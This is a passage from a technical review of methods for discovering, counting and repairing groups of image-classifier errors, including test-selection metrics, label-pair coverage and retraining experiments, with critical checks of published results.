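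Even when people agree that a cluster has a clear theme, the theme may not be the cause of the errors. Johnson and colleagues showed 15 computer science students groups of errors from a model that detects everyday objects. Some groups came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and the others were random samples. The students described where they thought the model did badly. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on a new sample of matching images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the class.

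Of the 136 descriptions that the researchers could check, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random samples, and only Domino's advantage over the random samples was statistically significant. The number of images in a group that fitted the description was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms select images with errors. A group of missed giraffes behind trees can look convincing even if the model detects most other giraffes behind trees. The three students who saw each group gave differing explanations for 75% of the groups from the two algorithms.

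Newer methods replace some of the human work with language models. HiBug2 uses GPT to propose attributes such as colour, pose and background and to tag every image, then searches for combinations of tags on which the classifier has low accuracy. Tagging takes about six seconds per image, and half an hour for 10,000 images when 50 requests run at once. The groups have readable descriptions from the start, but those descriptions cannot include an attribute that was never proposed.

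There can also be far too many groups. HiBug2 found 1,086 error groups for a single ResNet-18 on 4,250 photographs from five bear classes, one of them teddy bears. The model was 78% accurate on a separate test set. If its accuracy was similar on these photographs, it made about 935 mistakes, which is fewer than the number of groups. This is possible because the groups overlap, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the groups are not distinct faults. Fine-tuning on 20 photographs of white, sitting teddy bears raised accuracy from 50.0% to 87.5% on that group and from 84.0% to 86.2% on groups sharing one of its tags, but lowered it from 82.9% to 79.1% on unrelated groups.

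*CB-SLICE* (2026) reports that the number of groups strongly affects their quality, although researchers often choose it by rule of thumb. Its method sets the number with a model that predicts named concepts and then uses them to choose a label. The method also separates errors where the model got a concept wrong from errors where it recognised every concept but the combination was rare. The first kind requires better recognition of the concept, while more examples of the rare combination should help with the second. The extra model requires more computation.

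Comparing these methods is difficult because nobody knows all of a real model's faults. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tests them on 886 settings with known weak groups, caused by misleading correlations, rare examples or incorrect labels. Its own method usually performed best, followed by Domino. But *GH-ESD* (2025) argues that existing benchmarks mainly cover simplified correlations, so success on them may not carry over to the mixed causes behind a real wrong-label group.

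A more practical test is whether the groups lead to better training data than random selection. Chen and colleagues added about 500 photographs to the bear classifier's training set. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9% when the photographs were chosen to match the classifier's worst groups, and to 81.7% when they were chosen at random, so nearly two thirds of the improvement required no grouping.

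## Software-testing studies that count kinds of misclassification

A developer with new photographs cannot tell which of the model's labels are wrong until someone supplies the correct ones. Software testers have studied how best to use a limited amount of labelling, and several studies measure the variety of the failures found using pairs of correct and predicted labels.

### Choosing which images to label

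Suppose a company has 10,000 unlabelled photographs and enough money to label 100 of them. If its classifier is 88% accurate, a random hundred will contain about 12 failures. Most selection methods therefore look for photographs that the classifier is likely to get wrong. DeepGini, a common baseline, gives each photograph the score

ξ = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²)

The score is near zero when one class has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more classes. A photograph with class probabilities of 57.5%, 34.9%, 2.9% and 4.7% scores 0.54, while one with 97% for a single class and 1% for each of three others scores 0.06.

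Such a method may select the same mistake many times. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) compares two sets of ten images. The first contains seven failures, several of them nearly alike, and the second contains four failures with four different causes. The paper prefers the second set because testers want to find separate faults, and repeated failures from one fault add little.

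Wang, Choi and colleagues argue against aiming for diversity in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*. They say testers should pick the inputs most likely to be misclassified, because the purpose of testing is to find misclassified inputs. Some methods try to do both. *CAFD* (2026) describes one called Robust Test Selection, which uses the model's output probabilities to sort images into suspicious, probably correct and noise. It selects the suspicious images first and also considers how varied the selection is.

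The effort of labelling matters less for adversarial inputs, because a developer who attacks labelled photographs already knows their true labels and can see which ones the classifier now gets wrong. But she may still have to choose which of several thousand failures to examine by hand or add to the training data.

### Label pairs as fault types

Gao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Test Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a selection method called ATS. They also introduced the term "fault type" for a label pair. (*Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) writes the arrow the other way, so that 7 → 9 means a 9 that the model labelled 7. The number of pairs stays the same, but anyone comparing lists from different papers needs to check the direction.)

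ATS cannot use label pairs to choose images, because the true labels are still missing at that stage. It uses the model's output probabilities instead. According to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, ATS converts each image's probabilities into a set of intervals, called its fault pattern. It then favours uncertain images whose patterns differ from those already chosen. Researchers count the label pairs afterwards to score the selection:

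fault-type coverage = distinct label pairs among the failures found / distinct label pairs among all failures in the pool

The invented table of attacked cat, dog, ship and truck images has 165 errors, which include all 12 possible pairs of true and wrong labels. Suppose two testers can each examine 20 of the images. The first finds 18 failures, all of them cat → dog or dog → cat, so her coverage is 2/12, or 17%. The second finds only eight failures, but each is a different confusion between an animal and a vehicle, so his coverage is 8/12, or 67%. The denominator counts only the pairs that occur in the pool, so it would be 11 if no trucks were labelled as dogs.

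Calculating the denominator of coverage requires the true label of every failure in the pool. Researchers can do this when they already have the labels, but a company with unlabelled photographs can't. Studies usually plot coverage against the number of selected images and report the area under the curve, which is larger when a method finds many pairs early.

### Neuron sensitivity and the value of variety

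Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, select images by how strongly the network reacts to a small change. Their method, NSS, works as follows:

1. Make a slightly altered copy of each image, for example by rotating or blurring it.
2. Run the image and its copy through the network, and record how much each neuron's output changes.
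3. Find the 10% of neurons whose outputs change most across the pool.
4. Add up the changes in those neurons for each image, and select the images with the highest totals.

If two sensitive neurons change from 0.4 to 0.3 and from 0.5 to 0.3, the image scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Huang and colleagues argue that this score can reveal mistakes that DeepGini misses, because a network may be confident in a wrong label while its inner neurons are unstable. Strong attacks often produce confident wrong labels, so the argument could apply to adversarial inputs, but the researchers left these out because they wanted their pool of images to resemble photographs from real use. They made the pool by shifting, rotating, scaling, shearing or blurring ordinary test images, or by changing their contrast or brightness.

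The study compared NSS with seven other methods on eight combinations of network and dataset. The table gives averages over the eight combinations for five of the methods. The failure rates and accuracy gains are for selections of 5% of the pool, and the coverage scores summarise selections of up to 20%. NAC selects images that activate many neurons.

| Method | Failures among chosen images | Label-pair coverage score | Accuracy gain after retraining (points) |
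|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 74% | 86% | 6.2 |
| DeepGini | 56% | 80% | 4.8 |
| ATS | 53% | 77% | 4.8 |
| Random | 25% | 74% | 4.4 |
| NAC | 25% | 57% | 4.4 |

NSS had the highest coverage in all eight settings, but methods that found more failures did not always find more kinds of failure. In three of the settings, ATS found more failures than random selection but had lower coverage. On one network trained on clothing pictures, NSS found 2 to 3.5 times as many failures as random selection, depending on how many images it chose, but their coverage was almost equal, at 72.1% and 71.6%.

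Huang and colleagues retrained the networks on the original training set plus the chosen images with their true labels. The accuracy gains followed the number of failures more closely than the coverage score. NAC and random selection found the same share of failures and gave the same average gain, although their coverage differed by 17 points. In the three settings where ATS covered fewer pairs than random selection, adding 5% or 10% of the pool still improved accuracy more when ATS chose the images. On a digit network, NSS had higher coverage than DeepGini (92% against 85%), but DeepGini's images gave the larger gain at all four selection sizes.

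These results favour Wang and colleagues' position, at least for improving average accuracy. They also suggest that much of the gain did not depend on selection, since random images produced 4.4 of the 6.2 points. Any sample from the pool would have helped the networks learn about rotated and blurred images.

### A study with adversarial pools

*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* applies the same measure to adversarial inputs. The researchers attacked two networks trained on MNIST and two trained on clothing pictures, using the single-step gradient attack and JSMA, which changes a small number of influential pixels. They tuned the attacks so that the networks still labelled 58% to 75% of the images correctly. Each resulting pool of images could contain up to 90 label pairs.

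The selection method trains a small network to imitate the model under test, using only the labels the model gives. It then makes many slightly damaged copies of the imitation, for example by adding noise to its weights. It ranks an image highly if many damaged copies label it differently from the undamaged imitation. The idea is that such an image lies close to a decision boundary, so the real model is likely to mislabel it. A statistical test stops the process for each image once there is enough evidence either way, which avoids running all the copies on every image.

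The method is meant to test a model without access to its inner workings and without running it on every input. But making the pool with the single-step attack requires the model's gradients, which means running the model on those images. The savings would be more plausible if a developer reused an old pool to test a new model.

The researchers rank their method third for diversity, behind KDE and DSA, which both select images with unusual internal representations compared with the training images. The ranking holds if one counts how often each method came first in the 24 settings: nine times each for KDE and DSA, and five for the new method. By average score the new method comes sixth of ten. The table shows the averages for six of the methods, with the change in accuracy after retraining on the selected images:

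| Method | Average diversity score | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 0.75 | +0.8 |
| KDE | 0.71 | +9.5 |
| DeepGini | 0.58 | +3.7 |
| New method | 0.50 | +8.8 |
| NAC | 0.49 | +13.9 |
| Random | 0.47 | +11.7 |

DSA had the highest diversity and the smallest improvement of all ten methods. The new method was best or tied for best in 11 of the 24 settings, but its average was lower than random selection's because accuracy dropped by 10 to 28 points in three settings with the same MNIST network. The researchers measured accuracy on adversarial images they had set aside beforehand and did not attack the retrained models again, so even the large gains may not mean the models became more robust.

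Some figures in the paper cannot be correct. Six diversity scores exceed 1, although each is a fraction of a theoretical maximum. The failure scores don't fit the stated accuracies either. Each failure score is the number of failures found divided by the number of images selected or the number of failures in the pool, whichever is smaller. In one MNIST pool, the network labelled 58% of the images correctly, so a small random sample should score about 0.42. Random selection scored 0.87, which would normally require selecting 87% of the pool. Any method that selected that many images would find at least 69% of the failures, yet KDE scored 0.18. The comparison is weak evidence for or against any of these methods.

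### Counting feature clusters instead

Aghababaeyan and colleagues evaluate their method, DeepGD, by feature clusters instead of label pairs. They treat each cluster as a fault, based on the retraining test described earlier. The clustering uses both labels, so a cluster still partly reflects its label pair.

DeepGD searches for a whole set of images at once. It starts with 700 random sets of the required size and improves them over 300 generations by combining sets and replacing some of their images. It favors sets with a high average DeepGini score and high geometric diversity. DeepGD measures geometric diversity by using a separate image-recognition network to turn each image into a vector. The diversity score is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, while the more similar vectors (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) score 0.01. From the final sets,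 DeepGD takes the one with the best compromise between average DeepGini score and diversity.

The researchers tested DeepGD on unaltered images with six combinations of network and dataset. They scored each selection of images by dividing the number of clusters it found by the most it could have found. With 100 images, DeepGD averaged 47% across the six combinations, ATS and DeepGini 42% each, and random selection 12%. With 500 images, DeepGD reached 67% to 78%, depending on the combination, and ATS 63% to 72%. DeepGD's advantage over each of the main alternatives was statistically significant.

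Most of the improvement over random selection came from finding more failures, since DeepGini achieves about 30 of the 35 points without trying to select varied inputs. The scoring may also favour DeepGD, because its diversity goal uses features from the same image-recognition network as the clusters that are counted as faults. ATS doesn't have this advantage because it measures variety in the model's output probabilities.

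The researchers retrained each network on its original training data plus 300 selected images, then tested it on rotated, sheared, zoomed, brightened and blurred versions of the test images. Accuracy rose by an average of 8.8 points with DeepGD's images, 7.5 with those from ATS and 7.1 with those from DeepGini. The methods differed little on some networks. On clothing pictures, for example, accuracy rose by 7.7 points with DeepGD and 7.6 with ATS.

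The researchers had left some networks slightly undertrained so that retraining could improve them. For one digit network, adding 300 images from DeepGD raised accuracy on the original test set by 11.1 points, the same gain as adding all 10,000 test images. Much of the gain probably came from the additional training itself. A comparison with random images would help to settle this, but the retraining experiment did not include one.

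ATS, NSS and DeepGD each performed best overall in their own developers' experiments. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) points out that many evaluations consider only how well a method detects faults.

### Predicting confusable classes from their neurons

A developer can also look for likely label pairs without any true labels. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, built a tool called DeepInspect that compares the neurons each class activates. It sorts images by the label the model gives them and counts a neuron as active if its output exceeds 0.5. For each class it then calculates the share of images that activate each neuron. The distance between classes a and b is

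Δ(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (P(Nᵢ | a) − P(Nᵢ | b))² )

where P(Nᵢ | a) is the share of images labelled a that activate neuron i. Suppose there are three neurons. Images labelled "cat" activate them 90%, 20% and 60% of the time, images labelled "dog" 80%, 30% and 60%, and images labelled "truck" 10%, 90% and 20%. The distance from cat to dog is 0.14, and from cat to truck it is 1.14. DeepInspect would therefore expect the model to confuse cats with dogs.

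By default, the tool flags every pair whose distance is more than one standard deviation below the average. A stricter setting flags only the closest 1% of pairs. To check the results, the researchers measured how often the model confused each pair in labelled test images, averaging the two directions. They counted a pair as truly confused if its rate was more than one standard deviation above the average. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged pairs that were truly confused, and recall is the share of truly confused pairs that the tool flagged.

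| Dataset and model | Precision, default | Recall, default | Precision, closest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ordinary | 35% | 78% | 100% |
| COCO with gender labels, ordinary | 33% | 83% | 100% |
| imSitu, ordinary | 45% | 17% | 62% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 26% | 72% | 80% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 5% | 62% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, small robust network | 40% | 80% | none reported |
| CIFAR-10, large robust network | 43% | 60% | none reported |
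| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet | 63% | 100% | none reported |

COCO contains everyday scenes, and imSitu contains pictures of activities. Models for these datasets can give an image several labels, so a confusion means that the model reports two things, such as a keyboard and a mouse, when only one is present. A wrong-label group instead contains inputs that each receive the same single wrong label.

The paper's headline precision for confusion errors, 72.6%, is the unweighted average of the five figures in the last column, all from ordinary models. The tool flagged 31 pairs on COCO and 4,995 on ImageNet, and precision across all the flagged pairs is 23%. Precision on ImageNet is still far better than the 1.3% expected from random choice, but a simpler method that compares the classes' weight vectors in the last layer reached 32% there.

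Only the three CIFAR-10 networks were robust models. CIFAR-10's ten classes form 45 pairs when both directions count as one, so the closest 1% would be less than one pair. The default setting flagged seven to ten pairs per network, and the network actually confused three to five of them. For all three networks, the tool identified cat and dog, bird and deer, and automobile and truck.

All the test images were unaltered, including those for the robust models. Tian, Zhong and colleagues conclude that confusion errors are a separate problem from adversarial changes and need different techniques. However, all three pairs are also among the main confusions in the averaged matrix of 19 robust CIFAR-10 models under attack. A developer could reasonably use DeepInspect to decide which pairs to attack first, although the researchers did not test it for that purpose.

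The distance from cat to dog equals the distance from dog to cat, so the tool cannot predict which direction is worse. The two directions can differ widely, as in the earlier MNIST table.

The tool also calculates a "bias" score, which compares how close two classes are to a third:

bias(a, b, c) = |Δ(c, a) − Δ(c, b)| / (Δ(c, a) + Δ(c, b))

If "truck" is 0.4 from "ship" and 1.1 from "cat", the score is 0.7/1.5, or 0.47. This could help a developer guess which true classes will be most common among the images wrongly labelled "truck". The tool averages the score over many third classes and ranks pairs of classes by the result. Among the top 1% of pairs, its average precision was 66.8% for the five ordinary models.

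In a small retraining trial, the researchers added 105 photographs from the web, each showing an object from a commonly confused pair by itself. After retraining on COCO, the confusion rate fell from 0.23 to 0.16 for baseball bats and gloves, and from 0.14 to 0.10 for refrigerators and ovens. The trial had no model retrained on 105 random photographs for comparison, so it is uncertain how much the choice of pairs mattered.

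### What a count of pairs leaves out

Label-pair coverage counts each pair once, however many examples produce it. In the invented table, cat → dog and dog → cat account for half of the 165 errors but only a sixth of the pairs. Ship → dog and truck → dog make up another sixth of the pairs with only five errors. A rare pair may also come from a single image whose true label is doubtful.

Weighting each pair by its share of the errors would reverse the order of the two testers. The first, who found only confusions between cats and dogs, would score 50%, and the second would score 25%. But the second tester's confusions between animals and vehicles could be more dangerous in a car. Neither version of the score accounts for harm, so a developer who knows which mistakes are serious should give those pairs larger weights.

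Coverage also depends on the attack that produced the pool. If a ten-class model gives every misclassified image one of only two labels, at most 18 of the 90 pairs can appear. Because coverage counts only pairs found in the pool, a selection containing all 18 would score 100%, even if a targeted attack could easily produce many of the other 72. The score therefore doesn't show how heavily the attack favored certain labels. In the study with adversarial pools, random selection averaged 0.39 coverage on images from the single-step attack and 0.56 on those from JSMA. The selection rule was the same, so at least part of the difference probably comes from how each attack spread its wrong labels. JSMA is designed to aim at a chosen label, so the choice of targets may also have affected the number of pairs.

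The score may also overstate or understate the number of faults. If a model labels almost any unclear picture "cat", one fault can produce nine pairs, one for each other true class. A tester who finds all nine would appear to have made nine discoveries, whereas grouping by wrong label would put them all under "cat". One pair can also cover several faults, as with the black bears labelled "sloth bear", and finding the second cause adds nothing to the score. DeepGD's clusters avoid some of these miscounts, but only to the extent that the chosen image features capture the real causes.

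The measure loses its purpose when there are very many classes. On ImageNet, almost every failure would be a new pair, so coverage would rise with nearly every failure found. With few classes, the measure can fail to reflect a repair. If retraining reduces cat → dog from 45 errors to one, the pair still counts, and the number of fault types stays at 12.

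## Retraining experiments that add data group by group

After counting the errors in each label pair, a developer still has to decide how many new training images each pair should get. She can divide the images among the pairs according to the number of errors or the harm those errors do, and the two rules can give very different allocations. Several experiments have retrained models on groups of failures or on confused classes, but few of them separate the benefit of the grouping from the benefit of more data or more training.

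### Dividing 1,000 images

In the invented table of attacked cats, dogs, ships and trucks, cat → dog accounts for 45 of the 165 errors. If the developer allocates 1,000 new images in proportion to each pair's share of the errors, cat → dog gets about 273, dog → cat 230, ship → truck 133 and truck → ship 109. The other eight pairs share the remaining 255.

To divide by cost, she multiplies the number of errors n in each pair by the cost c of one such error:

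images for a pair = 1,000 × (n × c) / (sum of n × c over all pairs)

Suppose that confusing an animal with a vehicle counts ten times as much as confusing two animals or two vehicles. The sum is then 543, so cat → dog falls to 83 images and cat → truck rises from 61 to 184.

| Kind of error | Errors | Images by share of errors | Images by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One animal labelled as the other | 83 | 503 | 153 |
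| One vehicle labelled as the other | 40 | 242 | 74 |
| Animal labelled as a vehicle | 27 | 164 | 497 |
| Vehicle labelled as an animal | 15 | 91 | 276 |

Yet if the developer uses each pair's share for images of its true class, both plans require almost the same number of images from each class. The first requires about 364 cats, 303 dogs, 182 ships and 152 trucks, and the second 359, 291, 188 and 162. But the first mostly needs cats that the model could mistake for dogs, while the second mostly needs cats that it could mistake for ships or trucks. A developer who orders 360 assorted cats loses the benefit of the cost weighting, so she first has to find out what makes the model mistake a cat for a truck.

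Cost weighting also magnifies the effect of chance. One more cat labelled as a ship would add about 6 images to that pair under the first plan and about 16 under the second. Neither plan accounts for how much an extra image helps. If a trial batch of 50 images removes many ship → truck errors but hardly any cat → dog errors, it makes sense to move some of the budget to ships, even though cat → dog is the larger group.

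### Altered images or new photographs

For the cat → dog group, the developer can add the attacked cat images, labelled "cat", or collect new photographs. The attacked images take little work to add because their true labels are already known. But they show the same cats, with changes computed against the old weights. The network that Thakur and colleagues retrained learned its stored adversarial images but still failed under new attacks. Attacked images are more useful in adversarial training, which generates new ones as the weights change.

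New photographs make more sense when the training set lacks certain kinds of cat, such as dark ones. Adding only cats could make the model more likely to predict "cat", so that it would mislabel fewer cats as dogs but more dogs as cats. Including dogs that resemble the mislabelled cats would give the model examples from both sides of the boundary, so a mixture is safer unless a trial shows otherwise.

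### Retraining on one cluster of failures

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* directly tested whether similar failures have a common remedy by retraining a network on 85% of one cluster of failures and testing it on the rest. For each CIFAR-10 network, the clusters came from the images it mislabelled in the training and test sets, 2,880 for a 12-layer network and 3,575 for a ResNet20. The true and wrong labels were only two of the 514 features for each image. The researchers reduced the features to fewer dimensions, then used an algorithm that finds dense regions and treats isolated images as noise. They tried many settings and kept those that gave compact, well-separated clusters.

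The labels therefore influence the clusters but do not define them. Each label is a single feature, presumably encoded as a class number. In CIFAR-10's usual numbering, cat is 3, deer is 4 and dog is 5, so "cat" would count as closer to "deer" than to "dog", even though the numbers are arbitrary.

The researchers ran the test five times for each of the ten largest clusters. For the 12-layer network, accuracy on the held-out images ranged from 55% to 80% and averaged 67%, compared with an average of 28% on the other clusters. For the ResNet20, it ranged from 57% to 78% and averaged 69%, compared with an average of 30% on the other clusters.

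The original networks had mislabelled all these images, so accuracy started at zero. Retraining on one cluster corrected more than a quarter of the failures in the others. The researchers suggest that fixing one fault partly fixes related ones. But the figure hardly depended on which cluster they added, staying between 27.1% and 28.6% for the 12-layer network. A simpler explanation is that any retrained network makes somewhat different mistakes and so gets some of the old failures right. Retraining on the original data alone would test this. If it also corrected about 28%, the added cluster would account for the other 39 points.

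The held-out images may also have been too easy. The clusters mixed training and test images, and the retraining data included the whole original training set, so the network had probably trained on some of the held-out images.

Even so, a gap of 39 points is good evidence that images with similar features and labels often respond to the same new data. It is weaker evidence about wrong-label groups, because the researchers never added a whole group. A more direct test would retrain on one cluster of cats labelled as dogs, then compare the improvement in the other clusters labelled "dog" with the improvement in clusters that have different wrong labels. The published averages combine these two kinds of cluster. If a shared wrong label usually meant a shared cause, the "dog" clusters should improve more.

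*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) repeats the cluster test on digits, road images, Android apps and film reviews, using three randomly chosen clusters from each. For digits, retraining on 85% of a cluster raised accuracy by 67 points on the rest of that cluster and by 21 points on other clusters, a gap of 46 points. For the other kinds of data, the gap was between 49 and 68 points. The researchers clustered the digits by features from a ResNet-50, apparently without using the labels, so visual similarity alone may be enough to cause such a gap.

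### Two ways to retrain, and a random baseline

The same study compares two retraining set-ups. In one, the network trains further on the selected inputs alone. In the other, it trains on them together with the original training set. The selections were small (50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs), and the researchers measured accuracy on the rest of the pool. The table shows the average change over the four sizes:

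| Pool | Selected inputs only (points) | With the original training set (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Road images, half of them attacked | +7.9 | +27.9 |
| Road images, the seven other settings | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Android apps, all seven settings | +1.1 | +0.1 |

The road-image models predict a steering angle, so "accuracy" for them means one minus the root-mean-square error. The researchers conclude that including the original data works better for road images. The average advantage in their table is 2.06 points, although their summary gives 3.06. All of this advantage comes from the attacked pool, and in the other seven settings, training on the selected inputs alone did slightly better on average. A developer who adds attacked images should probably keep the original training set, but for other additions she would need to try training with and without it.

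The study also includes random selection, which makes it possible to check whether finding more clusters leads to better retraining. In one test, half of a pool of 10,000 digits were attacked images, and the network labelled 50% of the pool correctly. These are averages over the four selection sizes:

| Selection method | Failures selected | Clusters found | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
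| Random | 61 | 11.3 | 38.3 |
| DSA (images unlike the training data) | 125 | 6.8 | 37.0 |
| KMNC (images that vary neuron outputs) | 15 | 2.5 | 37.4 |
| DeepReduce (images that imitate the whole pool) | 60 | 11.8 | 9.8 |

KMNC selected only 15 failures from two or three clusters, yet retraining on them produced almost as large a gain as random selection did. The network may have learned to ignore a noise pattern common to the attacked digits, whatever their labels. Or retraining may have changed the weights enough that the stored perturbations no longer fooled the network. In either case a new attack could still succeed, but the researchers did not run one. Neither the number of failures nor the number of clusters explains why DeepReduce did so much worse.

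Across all 22 classification settings, DSA found the most clusters but had the worst average result after retraining, a loss of 0.3 points. Drops of 23 and 28 points on two pools of newer Android apps account for much of this loss. On ordinary digits, DSA found between 7.5 and 12.8 clusters, while random selection found at most 1.5. Random selection still produced larger gains on all three networks: 3.9, 2.6 and 1.0 points, compared with 3.7, 2.0 and 0.4 for DSA. These gains are in overall accuracy, so they do not rule out a larger benefit for the selected clusters.

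### Repairing one confused pair

A developer can also act on the two confused classes without collecting any images. Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization*, compared five ways of doing this. They measured confusion as the average of two rates, the share of cats labelled "dog" and the share of dogs labelled "cat". Four of the methods fine-tune the network, which means training an already trained network further. The last changes only its outputs. The table gives results for cats and dogs on two CIFAR-10 networks:

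| Method | What changes | ResNet-18 accuracy | ResNet-18 confusion | VGG-11 accuracy | VGG-11 confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 87.5% | 9.6% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | More training as before | 87.8% | 9.9% | 91.8% | 7.6% |
| Weighted augmentation | The network sees cats and dogs more often | 87.8% | 9.7% | 91.9% | 7.2% |
| Weighted batch normalisation | Cats and dogs count more when the network rescales its internal values | 84.9% | 6.7% | 90.7% | 5.4% |
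| Weighted loss | Cat–dog mistakes add more to the loss | 87.6% | 10.0% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| Distance-based regularisation | Training pushes the average representations of the two classes apart | 87.8% | 8.9% | 74.0% | 9.1% |
| Weighted output smoothing | A constant below 1 reduces the cat and dog scores | 86.5% | 7.1% | 90.6% | 5.3% |

The largest reductions in confusion came with new errors of other kinds. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, weighted batch normalisation lowered confusion on the ResNet-18 by 3.2 points, or about 64 of the 2,000 test cats and dogs. Accuracy over all 10,000 test images fell by 2.9 points, or 290 images, so the network must have made about 354 more mistakes of other kinds.

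Output smoothing shows how this can happen. Suppose a network gives a picture of a dog probabilities of 45% for "cat", 40% for "dog" and 15% for "frog". Multiplying the cat and dog probabilities by 0.1 leaves "frog" with the highest score, so the label is still wrong but no longer counts as cat–dog confusion.

The kinds of errors a network makes can change even when its accuracy doesn't. Distance-based regularisation left the ResNet-18's accuracy at the fine-tuned level and removed about 20 cat–dog mistakes, so about 20 other mistakes must have replaced them. That exchange may be worthwhile if confusing cats with dogs is unusually harmful.

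Zhong and colleagues also published full confusion matrices for the VGG-11. With weighted batch normalisation and output smoothing, the network confused cats and dogs with other classes more often. Distance-based regularisation eliminated dog → cat errors but increased cat → dog errors, and the network also labelled more images from other classes as dogs or frogs. The averaged confusion score does not show such a change of direction. With the weighted loss, training was unstable, and the more common direction of error changed between passes through the data.

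Of the five methods, weighted augmentation is the closest to collecting more images of cats and dogs, and it had little effect. The researchers suggest that a shortage of examples did not cause the errors, since every CIFAR-10 class has the same number of training images. But weighted augmentation only repeats existing photographs, so new photographs of unusual cats could still help.

Repairing two pairs at once, with automobile–truck added to cat–dog, was harder. Distance-based regularisation reduced average confusion on the ResNet-18 from 6.8% to 6.5%, with no significant loss of accuracy. Weighted batch normalisation at a stronger setting reduced it to 5.0%, but accuracy fell from 87.7% to 84.7%.

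Results were better for COCO photographs, where a model can give an image several labels. The weighted loss cut confusion between "person" and "bus" from 23.3% to 12.4% with almost no change in average precision. A multi-label model can correct a mistake by dropping the extra label, whereas a single-label classifier must always choose a class.

All these tests used unaltered images. Weighted batch normalisation and output smoothing shrink the regions that the network labels "cat" and "dog", which brings a boundary closer to some correctly labelled cat images. Those images might be easier for an attacker to push into a third class.

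### Generated images and lost labels

Generated images can easily fill a data plan, provided that they still show the class on their label. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, made such images with a tool called DeepWalk. It trains a generative network on the available photographs, finds a short numerical code for each photograph, and changes the code to produce a new image, for example turning a standing dog into one lying down. DeepWalk does not limit the change to a small bound ε.

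They counted how many different wrong labels the failures received. For CIFAR-10, where most tools reached nearly all ten labels, they also measured how evenly the failures were spread:

evenness = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

Here p_c is the share of failures that received wrong label c. The paper prints K in place of log K, but its scores near 1 require the logarithm. The score is 1 when all wrong labels are equally common and 0 when every failure gets the same one. The invented cat, dog, ship and truck table scores 0.98, although half of its errors are confusions between cats and dogs. Wrong labels can therefore be evenly spread even when some label pairs are much more common than others.

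A later experiment retrained a ResNet-50 on failures from DeepWalk and four older tools. For a fairer comparison with DeepHunter, it used a random sample of DeepWalk's failures, about as many as DeepHunter's. DeepWalk's variety scores are for its full set of failures.

| Tool | Evenness on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, initially 93.77% | Wrong labels reached on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy, initially 76.15% |
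|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, reduced set | 0.99 | 93.96% | 849 | 80.75% |
| DeepHunter | 0.74 | 93.86% | 691 | 78.86% |
| TensorFuzz | not given | 93.83% | 297 | 78.32% |
| DeepSmart | 0.95 | 93.73% | 524 | 72.90% |
| DeepTest | 0.68 | 93.24% | 306 | 72.16% |

DeepWalk had the most variety and the largest gains, but variety does not explain the other results. DeepSmart's failures were spread more evenly than DeepHunter's, yet retraining on them lowered accuracy. TensorFuzz reached the fewest ImageNet labels and still raised accuracy by 2.2 points. DeepWalk's gains might also come from adding its generated images, whether or not the classifier got them wrong. A comparison with generated images that the classifier already labelled correctly would help show whether selecting failures mattered.

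Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses in accuracy to images that no longer show their true class. DeepSmart alters whole regions and can break up an object, while DeepTest may apply several distortions in a row. They used two automatic scores that compare generated images with real ones, and did not check the labels by hand. Both scores rated DeepTest's images worst, which fits the explanation, but they also rated DeepSmart's images above those of DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, whose images raised accuracy. A realistic picture of a dog labelled "cat" could also score well, because the scores don't measure whether labels are correct.

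Selecting only the pictures a classifier gets wrong raises the share with false labels. Suppose a tool generates 10,000 pictures labelled "cat", but 500 of them show dogs. A classifier that mislabels 5% of the real cats produces 475 genuine failures. If it also recognises 90% of the dogs, those 450 correct answers are counted as failures because they disagree with the label "cat". False labels therefore make up 5% of the generated pictures but nearly half of the apparent failures. Most of the 450 will be in the cat → dog group, which the developer wants to repair, and training on them would teach the classifier to call dogs cats. The developer should have people check a sample from every group before adding it. Attacks within a small bound largely avoid this problem because the altered picture still shows the original object.

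### Controls for crediting the groups

An experiment can show that the grouping helped only if it includes a comparison with adding the same number of randomly chosen images. Experiments on adversarial inputs also need new attacks on the retrained model. All of these experiments should test the other label pairs, in case retraining has moved errors to them.

| Study | Random images, same number | New attack after retraining | Other errors checked |
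|---|---|---|---|
| *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* | No | No | Average over other clusters |
| *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* | For selection methods, but not for cluster repair | No | Average over other clusters |
| Zhong and colleagues | No, but a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning | No | Full matrix for one network |
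| Yuan and colleagues | No, but similar numbers from DeepWalk and DeepHunter | No | Overall accuracy only |

Chen and colleagues' experiment with bear photographs included a random comparison and a check of unrelated groups, but no attacks. Thakur and colleagues ran new attacks but did not select data by group. None of these experiments combines all three controls.

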